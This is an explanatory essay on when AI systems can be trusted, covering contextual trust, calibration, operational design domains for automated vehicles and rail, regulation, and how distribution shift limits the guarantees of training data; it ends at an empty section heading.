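# Where and for how long an AI system can be trusted: operational design domains and the limits of training data

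## What it means to trust a system for a task, in a setting, at a time

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive cars, read medical scans and answer questions in ordinary language, but none of them works equally well in all conditions. A system that keeps a car in its lane on a dry motorway may fail to do so in snow. A program that reads X-rays accurately in the hospital that supplied its training images may be less accurate in a hospital with different scanners, or in the same hospital a few years later. People who depend on such systems need to know the conditions in which they are reliable, and for how long that will remain true.

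There are two common ways to mark that range. Carmakers and their regulators use an operational design domain, or ODD, a statement of the conditions (roads, weather, speed, time of day) in which engineers designed a system to work. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, researchers expect good performance only on cases that resemble those examples. Both are meant to set limits on trust, so it helps to define trust in a machine precisely.

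### The setting and the date

Philosophers usually describe trust as a relation between three things: A trusts B to do X. Kearns (2023), in *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate honours essay at Stanford, argues for adding a fourth, so that "A trusts B to do X in context C". In the essay's opening example, a friend who got a driving licence in a quiet suburb borrowed Kearns's car, took it into San Francisco and drove the wrong way down a one-way street, nearly hitting oncoming traffic. Kearns still lends the friend the car for solo trips around the neighbourhood but now comes along for any driving in the city. Whether Kearns trusts the friend to drive the car therefore depends on where.

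The idea is older than the notation. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, finds that philosophers and psychologists already agreed that trust varies with the situation as well as the task. Writing C as a separate term is still a useful reminder, because the situation is easy to forget when the trusted party is a machine.

Suppose a driver lets a lane-keeping system steer on a dry motorway in daylight. A camera finds the painted lines, software works out where the car sits between them, and the steering corrects any drift. Now put the same driver in the same car on a snowy road at night. A, B and X have not changed: the same person wants the same machine to keep the car in its lane. But snow has covered the lines, and the camera may fix on a tyre track or the edge of a snowbank instead. Reliance that was reasonable an hour earlier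 is now reckless, and only C is different. (How badly any particular car would steer is a matter for measurement. The example illustrates the form and is no evidence about a product.)

One could keep the three-part form and include the setting in the task, so that "keeping the lane in snow at night" becomes a different X. Kearns considers this objection and partly accepts it, since a speaker can always add detail to the description of an action. But Kearns replies that much of what affects trust, such as A's beliefs about B, is not part of the action B performs, and that the four-part form is easier to handle. For machines, a more practical reason to separate the setting from the task is that the setting can change halfway through a journey while the driver thinks the task is still the same. The driver presses the same button on both roads, and a description that merges setting and task hides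 the danger.

Trust in a system should also be tied to a date, because the system, its surroundings and its user can each change. The system changes when its manufacturer updates the software. Some AI systems also carry memories from one session to the next, and *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that their behaviour shifts over time in response to the user. The surroundings change when road crews move lanes or hospitals replace scanners. Users change too. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, says an operator's trust changes with observed behaviour, familiarity and practice. If a regulator approved a particular car in March for a particular motorway in dry weather, that approval may no longer be justified by September, even though every condition in it still holds.

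### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the willingness of a person or institution to depend on a system for a task when the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs that task in the conditions at hand. Reliance is the act of depending on the system, such as letting it steer or following its advice.

Much of the later work on trust in machines takes its terms from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated equipment. Lee and See class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Other writers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which Lee and See class as an intention, one step closer to behaviour. Under either definition, people can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. A driver may trust a lane-keeping system but not have time to switch it on.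 Hospital policy may require a nurse to follow alerts from a program she does not trust.

Users also hand over more control to some systems than to others. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) explains that users of a decision aid decide case by case whether to take its advice, whereas users of automated driving have to decide whether to trust the system as a whole. People who delegate the drive have far fewer chances to catch a mistake than people who review each piece of advice, so it matters more that they judge the setting correctly at the start.

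Trustworthiness is a property of the system, but it can change. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for people who test military systems, call it "context-relative and dynamic" and conclude that testers must assess it continuously. Tate defines a trustworthy system more broadly, as one that dependably does what its designers intended, that dependably avoids doing harm, and that the people who work with it will dependably use correctly. By that last requirement, a self-driving car that leaves its occupant idle for hours and then needs them to act suddenly and decisively is untrustworthy, even if it drives well the rest of the time.

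Tate's wider definition seems better wherever a person has to work with the machine. Tate cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary clinical practice, the systems raised costs without improving detection, and some patients fared worse. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are in a study. If so, the change of setting made the results worse by changing how doctors behaved, even though the task and the software stayed the same.

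### How well trust fits the system

Calibration, one of Lee and See's three measures of how well trust fits a system, is the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust and leads to misuse. Trust that falls short leads to disuse, in which people turn down automation that would have served them. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of automation.

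Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An invented example shows why calibration alone is not enough. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the lane-keeping system's capability is 1.0 on a dry motorway and 0.4 in snow, and a driver's trust is 0.7 in both. Over an even mix of trips, average trust equals average capability, so a survey could show perfect calibration even though the driver trusts the system too little by 0.3 on every dry trip and too much by 0.3 on every snowy one. The effects of these errors don't cancel, because undertrust on the dry road makes the trip somewhat less comfortable, while overtrust in the snow can be fatal.

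Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Functional specificity means that people distinguish between functions or modes when deciding what to trust, as when a driver trusts the car to hold a lane but not to change lanes. Temporal specificity means that trust rises and falls with the system's capability, and Lee and See also use the term for the adjustments people should make when the setting changes. In the formula, functional specificity concerns X, and temporal specificity concerns both C and the date.

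Low specificity can kill people, as Razin and Alexander's account of Patriot, an American missile-defence system, in the Iraq war of 2003 illustrates. Patriot batteries intercepted all nine ballistic missiles they engaged, but they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. The Army had earlier tested Patriot against aircraft with a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. The war involved tens of thousands of friendly sorties, many by aircraft with features absent from the tests. Patriot's operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but they had been trained to trust the system. Razin and Alexander stress that many causes contributed, and they do not present the case as a failure of machine learning. The case shows how success at one task (hitting missiles) can lead people to trust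 a system at another (telling a missile from a friendly aircraft) in conditions that nobody had tested.

Users of general-purpose AI systems can also carry expectations from one task to the next. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites work by Biswas and colleagues in which users' early experiences with a multi-purpose system shaped their expectations of it on later tasks, and they revised those expectations only cautiously.

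*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) reports that much empirical work still asks people for one overall rating of trust, which cannot show whether their trust tracks the system's capability in the conditions they meet. Similarly, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers use largely the same measures for calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, such as how often users follow the machine's predictions. It also cites a demanding standard from the automation literature, that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. A driver who trusts lane-keeping because of an advertisement may happen to be right on a dry motorway, but will trust it just as much in snow, even if the system works less well there.

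### Trust as not asking

Lee and See's measures compare trust with capability, whereas Kearns tries to explain what a trusting person is doing. On the contextual account, A trusts B to do X in C when A takes B's doing X as a means to one of A's own ends and, within C, has an unquestioning attitude about whether B will do it. The idea of an unquestioning attitude comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes it as dispositions to accept at once that B will do X and to deflect questions about it. The requirement about ends excludes cases such as an official who is certain that an enemy will invade and dreads it, since nobody would say that the official trusts the enemy to invade.

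Some philosophers would object to applying the word "trust" to machines. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the possibility of betrayal, and a car cannot betray anyone. Kearns answers that people make cars and phones so much a part of their own projects that a failure damages more than their convenience. This dispute matters little for deciding where reliance should end, because a driver who has stopped checking the steering runs the same risk whether we call it trust or reliance.

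A more troublesome feature of Kearns's account is that the context, C, consists only of facts about A, along with A's beliefs about B, about X, and about how B has done X in other settings. C therefore excludes black ice that the driver hasn't noticed. Such ice can affect whether the car holds its lane, and so whether it is trustworthy, without changing the driver's trust, which depends on what the driver believes about the road. Overtrust begins when the driver believes the road is safer than it is, and a driver who has stopped asking questions will find it hard to notice the mistake. Kearns's essay explains conditional trust well but leaves open when it is warranted.

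Few members of the public could work out for themselves which tasks, settings and times a system can be trusted for, which is one reason to be wary of asking them for more trust. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a US expert committee, expressly declines to advocate that the public broadly trust safety-critical systems (those whose failure can injure or kill) with machine-learning components. Such broad trust specifies no task, setting or time. The committee believes that building public trust means keeping people informed of risks and benefits. It says manufacturers should demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before wide use, instead of leaving investigators to find out after accidents. It also expects the rules on updates to expand to cover new versions of a model and changes in its surroundings.

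This caution can also do harm if it leads people to refuse a good system, particularly in medicine, as *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) notes. The sensible goal is calibrated trust, neither more nor less than the system merits, and that requires some way of stating where the system stops meriting trust.

### Words for the limits

The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. As BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces it, an ODD is the set of operating conditions that a driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to work in. These can include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. In an example from ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, a motorway system's ODD might be a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only.

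An ODD exit happens when conditions no longer satisfy the ODD, for instance when rain starts on that motorway. Fallback is what the system or its user does next, after an exit or a failure. Under assurance guidance from the University of York, the vehicle should detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by reaching a "minimum risk condition" such as a safe stop. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether the system is still within its limits.

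The training distribution describes how likely each kind of case is in the data a model learned from. If one training image in a thousand shows snow, snow has a probability of 0.001. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the cases the system meets in use. A car trained on those images will meet a large shift if it spends the winter in northern Norway. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single case unlike those the training distribution produces, such as a road covered in volcanic ash. Shift can happen without OOD inputs, for example when rare, difficult cases become common.

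A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Tate describes the closely related assurance case, which gives the relevant authorities enough justified confidence to permit a system's use "in specified contexts". On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must also keep monitoring and reporting performance after deployment.

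People who accept all of these terms still disagree about where reliance should end. Some say it should end at the edge of the declared ODD. Others say it should end at the limits of the training data, whatever conditions the manufacturer has declared. A third group argues that no limit drawn in advance stays accurate, and that only fresh evidence from use can keep trust warranted. A fourth holds that training on a sufficiently broad range of data makes fixed limits less necessary. People also disagree about who must detect when a system has crossed the limit, which could be the driver, a monitor inside the system, the manufacturer or a regulator.

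## The view that trust should end where a declared operating domain ends

Safety engineers assume that no machine is safe in all conditions. A crane has a rated load and a lift has a maximum number of passengers, and people don't see these limits as defects. On this view, an automated vehicle should have a similar limit. Its maker should state the conditions in which it is safe, prove that it is safe in them, and prevent its use in any others. People should trust the vehicle only in those conditions.

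The argument is mainly about evidence. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022), a study of how the car industry defines ODDs, says that a given level of safety holds only in a clearly specified and tested ODD, and that nobody can guarantee any level outside it. A car may steer well ten kilometres beyond its approved area, but a passenger who relies on it there has no test results to justify doing so. A stated limit also bounds what testers must cover, and it helps to settle who is responsible for a crash. The maker would be responsible if the vehicle was inside its ODD, and perhaps the operator if it was outside, for example because the operator sent it out in a snowstorm.

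Companies have mostly started with a small domain. Heyn and colleagues describe automated vehicles confined to factory sites, harbours and mines, whose makers hoped to apply the lessons on motorways. Robotaxi firms such as Waymo have widened their service areas in stages.

### From a definition to a taxonomy

SAE defines an ODD in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. SAE first issued it in 2014 and prepared the 2021 revision with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A newer edition may be close, since GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an item called "SAE J3016-2026" on a UN working group's agenda for December 2026.

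J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no automation and so no ODD. Systems at Levels 1 to 4 each work within a limited ODD, and a Level 5 system, which nobody yet sells, would have an unlimited one. A system's level describes how much of the driving it does, while its ODD describes where and when. A high level therefore doesn't imply a wide domain. A Level 4 shuttle, for example, can do all of its own driving but be restricted to one car park.

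From Level 3 up, the ODD also determines when a person may stop watching the road. According to a UN rule on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, only an automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) may let the driver disengage, because only such a system can by definition manage all situations "reasonably expected" within its ODD. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request, while a Level 4 system must handle its own failures and exits from the ODD.

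J3016 does not specify what an ODD should contain or how to argue that it is complete. Heyn and colleagues found rival proposals that included flat lists of conditions, a detailed model of road structures, and descriptions of the system's own capabilities. They also interviewed 13 people, most of them at parts suppliers and carmakers in Sweden, the United States, China and Japan. All 13 accepted the SAE definition and said the industry had no standard format for writing an ODD down. Some assumptions about the setting never reached the people who built the software.

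ISO 34503, which ISO published the following year, supplies a common structure. It sorts the attributes of an ODD into three groups:

- Scenery covers the physical surroundings, such as zones, road types and surfaces, junctions, tunnels and roadworks.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles such as smoke and dust, lighting and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

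A buyer or regulator can use the taxonomy to compare two ODDs line by line, and a reviewer who finds nothing listed under "particles" knows to ask about smoke. The taxonomy doesn't specify how much rain is too much for a manufacturer's system.

### From a written domain to a safe stop

Heyn and colleagues' interviewees described different ways of writing an operational design domain (ODD). In one, engineers started with a use case, identified the places where it would actually occur, and recorded the conditions there. In another, they started with a rough ODD, kept only the use cases that fitted it, and widened it as they learned what the system could do.

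Consider an invented shuttle that carries patients and visitors around a hospital site, with no driver on board. (EU type-approval rules on EUR-Lex already cover fully automated vehicles that carry passengers within a predefined area.) Its engineers want a top speed of 20 km/h and need to know how much rain they can allow. Suppose its sensors reliably detect a pedestrian at 25 metres in light rain, but only at 8 metres once the rain exceeds 5 millimetres an hour. The shuttle takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 m/s², which is gentle enough for standing passengers. Its stopping distance is

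d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. At 20 km/h, or about 5.6 m/s, the shuttle needs about 10.5 metres to stop. That fits easily into 25 metres but not into 8. At 10 km/h it needs only about 3.3 metres. The engineers can therefore permit normal service in light rain, rule it out in heavy rain, and use 10 km/h as a safe way of reaching the next stop when a downpour starts during a trip.

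A full specification would run to many pages. Six attributes are enough to show the form:

| Attribute and ISO 34503 group | Permitted values | Action on exit |
|---|---|---|
| Route (scenery) | A mapped loop of 2.4 km on hospital roads | Stop before leaving the mapped road and call the control room |
| Road surface (scenery) | Dry or wet asphalt, without snow, ice or standing water | Brake gently to a halt at the roadside and send for a staff driver |
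| Rain (environmental conditions) | Up to 5 mm per hour | Slow to 10 km/h, go on to the next stop, let passengers off and wait |
| Light (environmental conditions) | Sunrise to sunset | Start no loop that would end after sunset; if delayed, end the trip at the next stop |
| Shuttle's own speed (dynamic elements) | Up to 20 km/h | Brake back to 20 km/h; if the speed does not fall within two seconds, make an emergency stop |
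| Other road users (dynamic elements) | Pedestrians, wheelchair users, cyclists, cars, vans and ambulances not on an emergency call | Pull over, wait for the road user to pass, and call the control room after one minute |

Engineers derive tests from each row. Some check that the shuttle drives safely at ordinary values and right at the limit, for example in rain of 5 millimetres an hour. Others go just past the limit, to 6 millimetres, and check that the shuttle detects this and slows down. Testing three values for each of six attributes in every combination would take 3⁶ = 729 runs. If engineers only require every *pair* of values to occur together in at least one run, 18 well-chosen runs are enough, but these may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a cyclist on wet asphalt under a low sun.

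Much of this testing happens in simulation, and a simulator has a limited domain too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 proposal to amend the draft UN rules on automated driving. The amendment would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. If the simulated raindrops do not scatter laser light as real ones do, a thousand simulated wet trips provide little evidence about the shuttle's rain limit.

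The shuttle also needs a way to observe every attribute. A clock and a table of sunset times are enough for light, and a rain gauge is enough for rain. Ice and unfamiliar road users are harder to detect, and whether software can reliably recognise such exits from the domain is a separate problem. It helps to act before the shuttle leaves its domain. DGITM (2022), a guide from the French transport ministry, cites a traffic-law provision that requires an automated system to request a takeover when its conditions of use no longer hold or when it predicts that they soon won't. The shuttle applies the same principle by not starting a loop shortly before sunset.

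Finally, in April 2026 SAE proposed a clarification to the UN guidance on the fallback, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the proposal, a feature that exits its ODD must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not the feature relies on a person to take over. The lane outside the emergency department would not be such a location for the hospital shuttle.

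The simple version of the view also rules out trusting the fallback, which begins when the shuttle leaves its ODD and still requires it to see, steer and brake in the heavy rain. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence from a second, wider domain in which the shuttle performs only the fallback. Most of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar, a description of the region beyond the ODD where performance is degraded but still safe. The calculation for 10 km/h is a small piece of evidence of that kind.

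### The domain on paper and the conditions on the road

An ODD is part of a design and doesn't change with the weather, but the conditions the vehicle actually meets do. Engineers sometimes call these conditions the current operational domain. At noon the shuttle is on its loop in light rain and every condition in its ODD holds. At ten past, the rain gauge reads 7 millimetres an hour, which is above the ODD's limit of 5, so the shuttle is now outside its ODD.

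GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to replace the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", and to refer to "an ADS feature" instead of "the ADS" (automated driving system). The first change makes sense because sudden heavy rain can put a vehicle outside its operational design domain (ODD) without any rule being broken. The second matters because one vehicle can have several features, each with its own domain, and a car that is allowed to drive itself on a motorway at 100 km/h may not be fit to park itself in a crowded garage.

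A declared domain also differs from the range of conditions in which the system works. The shuttle might cope with 7 millimetres of rain because its engineers left a margin. It might also fail on a dry afternoon inside the ODD because of a combination of conditions nobody tested. The ODD records what the engineers intended to build, and only tests and the record of use show whether they succeeded. The declaration is one reason to believe that a system is trustworthy in certain conditions, but a poor one if the evidence behind it is weak.

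### What the law requires

Lawmakers used to set some of these limits themselves. The first UN rule on automated lane keeping, as reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, allowed the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It also initially limited the system to 60 km/h. The UN rules of June 2026 leave the manufacturer to describe and justify the domain.

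There are two instruments because countries approve vehicles in different ways. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China, and each country decides how much of the regulation to adopt. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement on the mutual recognition of approvals.

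Regulation No. 185 can enter into force no earlier than the end of January 2027. Under a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), member countries have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force only if no more than one-fifth of them do. UN News and Connected Automated Driving reported in the summer that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

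The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* examines the draft global regulation that a UN working party approved in January 2026. Under the draft, manufacturers must describe the system's operational design domain, including its geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. These items fit easily into the three groups of ISO 34503. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case arguing that the system is free from unreasonable risk and that they have validated it sufficiently for its intended scope. If in-service monitoring finds a safety-relevant occurrence, they must investigate it and use what they learn to revise their list of hazards.

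The draft follows the safety engineers' view closely, except that it sets no number for how safe is safe enough. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that vehicles must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", but Sidley finds no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), one of the drafting group's chairs said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach suits a fast-changing technology and domains that vary from a hospital loop to a national motorway network. But it also makes a declared ODD only as reliable as the authorities' examination of the argument behind it,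 and two competent authorities could reach different conclusions about the same shuttle.

Some national rules are more specific. China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car must bring itself to a minimum-risk condition if the person on standby fails to take over. Sidley thinks the US government will almost certainly not turn the UN text into regulations, though the text may still influence what American regulators regard as good evidence.

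The EU AI Act extends a similar idea beyond vehicles, though it doesn't require an ODD by that name. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use" given in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Organisations that deploy a high-risk system must follow those instructions. Under Article 10(4), the data sets used to develop the system must account for the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which it is meant to be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. For example, a company that sells emergency-triage software to rural clinics in Portugal could not safely rely on records from one large hospital in Stockholm.

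The Act thereby connects the declared domain to the data, which the SAE definition does not do. Aviation regulators are developing more detailed rules on how well data must cover a written domain. Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a provider who expects customers to ignore the stated limits cannot rely on those limits alone.

None of these duties binds providers yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act mostly affects cars, trains and aircraft indirectly. Article 2(2) leaves them to their own product laws, but EU rule-makers must take the Act's requirements into account when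 they write new rules under those laws.

### The same idea on the railway

The reasoning does not depend on roads. In 2025, the German standards bodies DIN and DKE published DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which defines the ODD for rail as a domain in which "a given AI system, or feature thereof," is designed to function. The wording is close to SAE's, with "AI system" in place of "driving automation system". Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) describe the specification in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the train maker Alstom, and argue that every AI application would benefit from an ODD.

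In their example, a model inspects photographs of factory welds for defects, and experts have set limits on the images it may judge. The brightness must be acceptable, the part may be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, and it may sit up to 5 millimetres from its expected position. These limits apply to the picture that reaches the model, whereas most of the shuttle's limits apply to its surroundings. An exit from the domain is therefore much easier to detect, since software can measure an image's brightness directly. But a picture can satisfy every limit and still show a type of weld that was absent from the model's training data.

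One of the specification's ten purposes for an ODD is to help developers work out which sensors or data they need to tell whether a system is inside its expected conditions. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare this to monitoring for data drift (significant distribution shift). They think detecting drift is feasible but responding to it is harder. If engineers have to retrain the model, they may also have to revise the ODD and validate the system again, which is slow and expensive.

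Declaring an operating domain will not by itself make AI safe enough for the most critical jobs on a railway. The strictest category in rail safety standards allows a function between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, or roughly one in 11,000 to 114,000 years of continuous running. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put the usual target for AI models at 80 to 99 per cent accuracy. A model that checked one image of the track per second with 99 per cent accuracy would make 36 mistakes an hour. The figures are not directly comparable, because few of those mistakes would be dangerous and other equipment could catch many of them, but the gap is still enormous. Narrowing the permitted light and weather would remove some of the hardest images, but it is hard to see how it could remove nearly all the errors. According to the paper, railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on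 it.

### A list with no natural end

The main difficulty with this view is that an engineer who tries to list every condition, object and event that could matter to a vehicle finds no natural place to stop. Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik raise this problem in the title of their 2019 paper, *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* The shuttle's table leaves out fog, steam from the hospital laundry, leaves that hide the kerb, dust thrown up by an air ambulance, and a patient walking with a drip stand. Each of these can interact with everything already on the list. Adding a seventh attribute with three test values raises the number of combinations from 729 to 2,187. Heyn and colleagues agree that designers would need to understand the environment completely to consider every attribute, and they call this infeasible where the environment is complex.

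Defenders of the ODD reply that the list doesn't need to be complete. The manufacturer can exclude by default any condition it does not list, so the shuttle is not permitted to run in fog even though nobody wrote "no fog". If an unlisted condition arises, the fallback handles it. This works well as a rule about responsibility, because the manufacturer must produce evidence before adding fog to the permitted conditions, and nobody can treat a condition as approved just because the list doesn't mention it.

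The view is less convincing as a rule for operating the shuttle. Every trip includes something that the table does not mention, such as a new bench or a pigeon, and a shuttle that stopped for all of them could never complete a trip. It should stop only for unlisted things that matter, but the list was supposed to establish which things those are. The shuttle also can't respond to leaving its domain unless a sensor or program detects the exit, and engineers are unlikely to have built a detector for a condition they never thought of.

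Engineers can meet part of this objection by writing limits in terms of effects instead of causes. The shuttle has a rain limit because rain shortens the distance at which it can detect a pedestrian. A rule that it may travel at 20 km/h only while its sensors have a clear view of at least 10.5 metres, plus a margin, would also cover fog, steam, dust, a dirty lens and causes nobody had foreseen. This seems the best form of the reply, but it does not help when the sensors have a clear view and the software misreads it. If the software classifies the patient with the drip stand as a signpost, and so predicts that the patient will stay still, the shuttle remains within every limit in the table and no fallback begins.

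The law does not depend on manufacturers foreseeing such cases. Under the UN rules, a safety case has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, but it does not have to show that the list of hazards is complete. The duty to monitor vehicles in service would make little sense if the list were complete. After a serious incident with a drip stand, the manufacturer would have to investigate it, report it and revise the list, and might then change the ODD. Because these revisions depend on experience in service, passengers in the first month rely on the version with the most gaps.

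## The view that trust should reach only as far as the training data

On the statistical view, people should trust a learned system only on cases like those in its training data, and ask for new evidence before trusting it on others. A written domain helps only as far as the data cover it. If a driverless hospital shuttle mistakes a patient with a drip stand for a signpost, for example, a statistician would look for the cause in its training images, which may include thousands of pedestrians but none like that patient.

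### What a test score guarantees

Engineers who build a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) normally set aside part of their data, train on the rest, and then count the classifier's mistakes on the part they set aside. Miller, Taori and colleagues explain in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that a low error rate on this test certifies performance only on new cases from exactly the same distribution as the test data.

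Statisticians call the assumption behind the test i.i.d., short for "independent and identically distributed". Identically distributed cases all come from the same source with the same probabilities, like repeated draws from one urn. Independent cases carry no information about one another. When both conditions hold, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured error is likely to be from the true one:

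P(|measured error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of test cases and ε is the tolerance. The inequality holds for any distribution, so engineers don't need to know the distribution of their data. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, applies the inequality to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. For a tolerance of 0.012, and at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding it, the engineers would need 26,393 independent images.

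A camera on a moving aircraft doesn't supply independent images, because each frame is almost the same as the one before. Pai's system examines 12 frames and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them. If the misses were independent, a 12.4 per cent chance of missing the sign in any one frame would leave only a 0.02 per cent chance of failing to confirm it. If glare instead hid the sign in either all 12 frames or none, the chance of failing to confirm it would be 12.4 per cent, about 620 times as high. Pai uses the independence assumption to set the requirements, but insists that engineers verify the finished system on data that violate this assumption.

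The requirement that inputs be identically distributed is no longer met whenever the setting changes. Pai's miss rate, for example, is constant only while the distribution of inputs stays stable.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input, such as an image, and y for its correct label, such as "pedestrian". Researchers distinguish three kinds of shift according to which probabilities change:

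- In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but the correct label for any given input, P(y|x), does not. A car trained mostly in sunshine moves to a rainy city, where it meets more wet roads, but a pedestrian in the rain is still a pedestrian.
- In label shift, the frequency of the labels P(y) changes, but the appearance of each kind of case, P(x|y), does not. A pneumonia detector moves from a hospital ward to a screening clinic, where far fewer patients have the disease.
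- In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes. A spam filter learns from people who never want supermarket offers and then serves someone who collects them, so the same email has a different correct label.

Label shift can make a system far less useful even if it recognises each kind of case as well as ever. Suppose the pneumonia detector catches 90 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly clears 90 per cent of those without it. About 82 per cent of its alarms are correct on a ward where 34 per cent of patients have pneumonia, but only about 8 per cent are correct in a clinic where 1 per cent have it.

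Real changes of setting often mix these kinds. The National Academies give the example of an imaging system that is trained on patients at a university hospital and then used for military veterans or people in rural areas. The committee explains that such a move tends to raise the error rate because training minimises the average error, which depends more on common cases than on rare ones. If the rare cases become common in the new setting, the average error rises.

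### Reweighting a test score

Suppose a car's object detector makes mistakes on 2 per cent of images in clear weather and 20 per cent in rain. The test set contains 90 per cent clear images and 10 per cent rainy ones, so the overall error is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

In a city where it rains half the time, the same detector's error is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

The error has nearly tripled, although the detector is no worse in either kind of weather.

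Engineers who know the new city's weather can predict this figure from the old test set by importance weighting, which means multiplying each case by the ratio of its probability in the new setting to its probability in the old one. Clear images get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and rainy images get 0.5/0.1, or 5. In a test set of 1,000 images, the detector makes 18 mistakes on the 900 clear images and 20 on the 100 rainy ones. After weighting, the clear-weather mistakes count as 10 and the rainy ones as 100, which makes 110 in 1,000, or 11 per cent. Engineers can also apply the weights during training, so that mistakes on rainy images count for more.

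The method assumes that a rainy image is equally hard in both places. If the new city has tropical downpours and the test set contained only drizzle, the error in rain will not be 20 per cent, and weighting images by the label "rain" will not reveal the difference.

Rare cases cause another problem. Suppose snow appears in one test image in 1,000 but in 20 per cent of images in the new setting, so each snowy image gets a weight of 200. A test set of 10,000 images would contain about ten snowy ones, and each mistake on one would raise the estimated error by two percentage points. If snow never appears in the old data, the weight is undefined, because calculating it means dividing 0.2 by zero. The engineers then have no snowy images on which to count mistakes, and reweighting the other images cannot make up for that. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes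 both problems and adds that missing coverage is typical of many modern tasks, where each input consists of many numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph.

Reweighting can even make learning worse. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues prove that some pairs of tasks look identical from the training data, yet reweighting greatly improves learning on one and badly harms it on the other. An engineer who has only those data cannot tell which of the two tasks they face.

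### A bound on the error in a new setting

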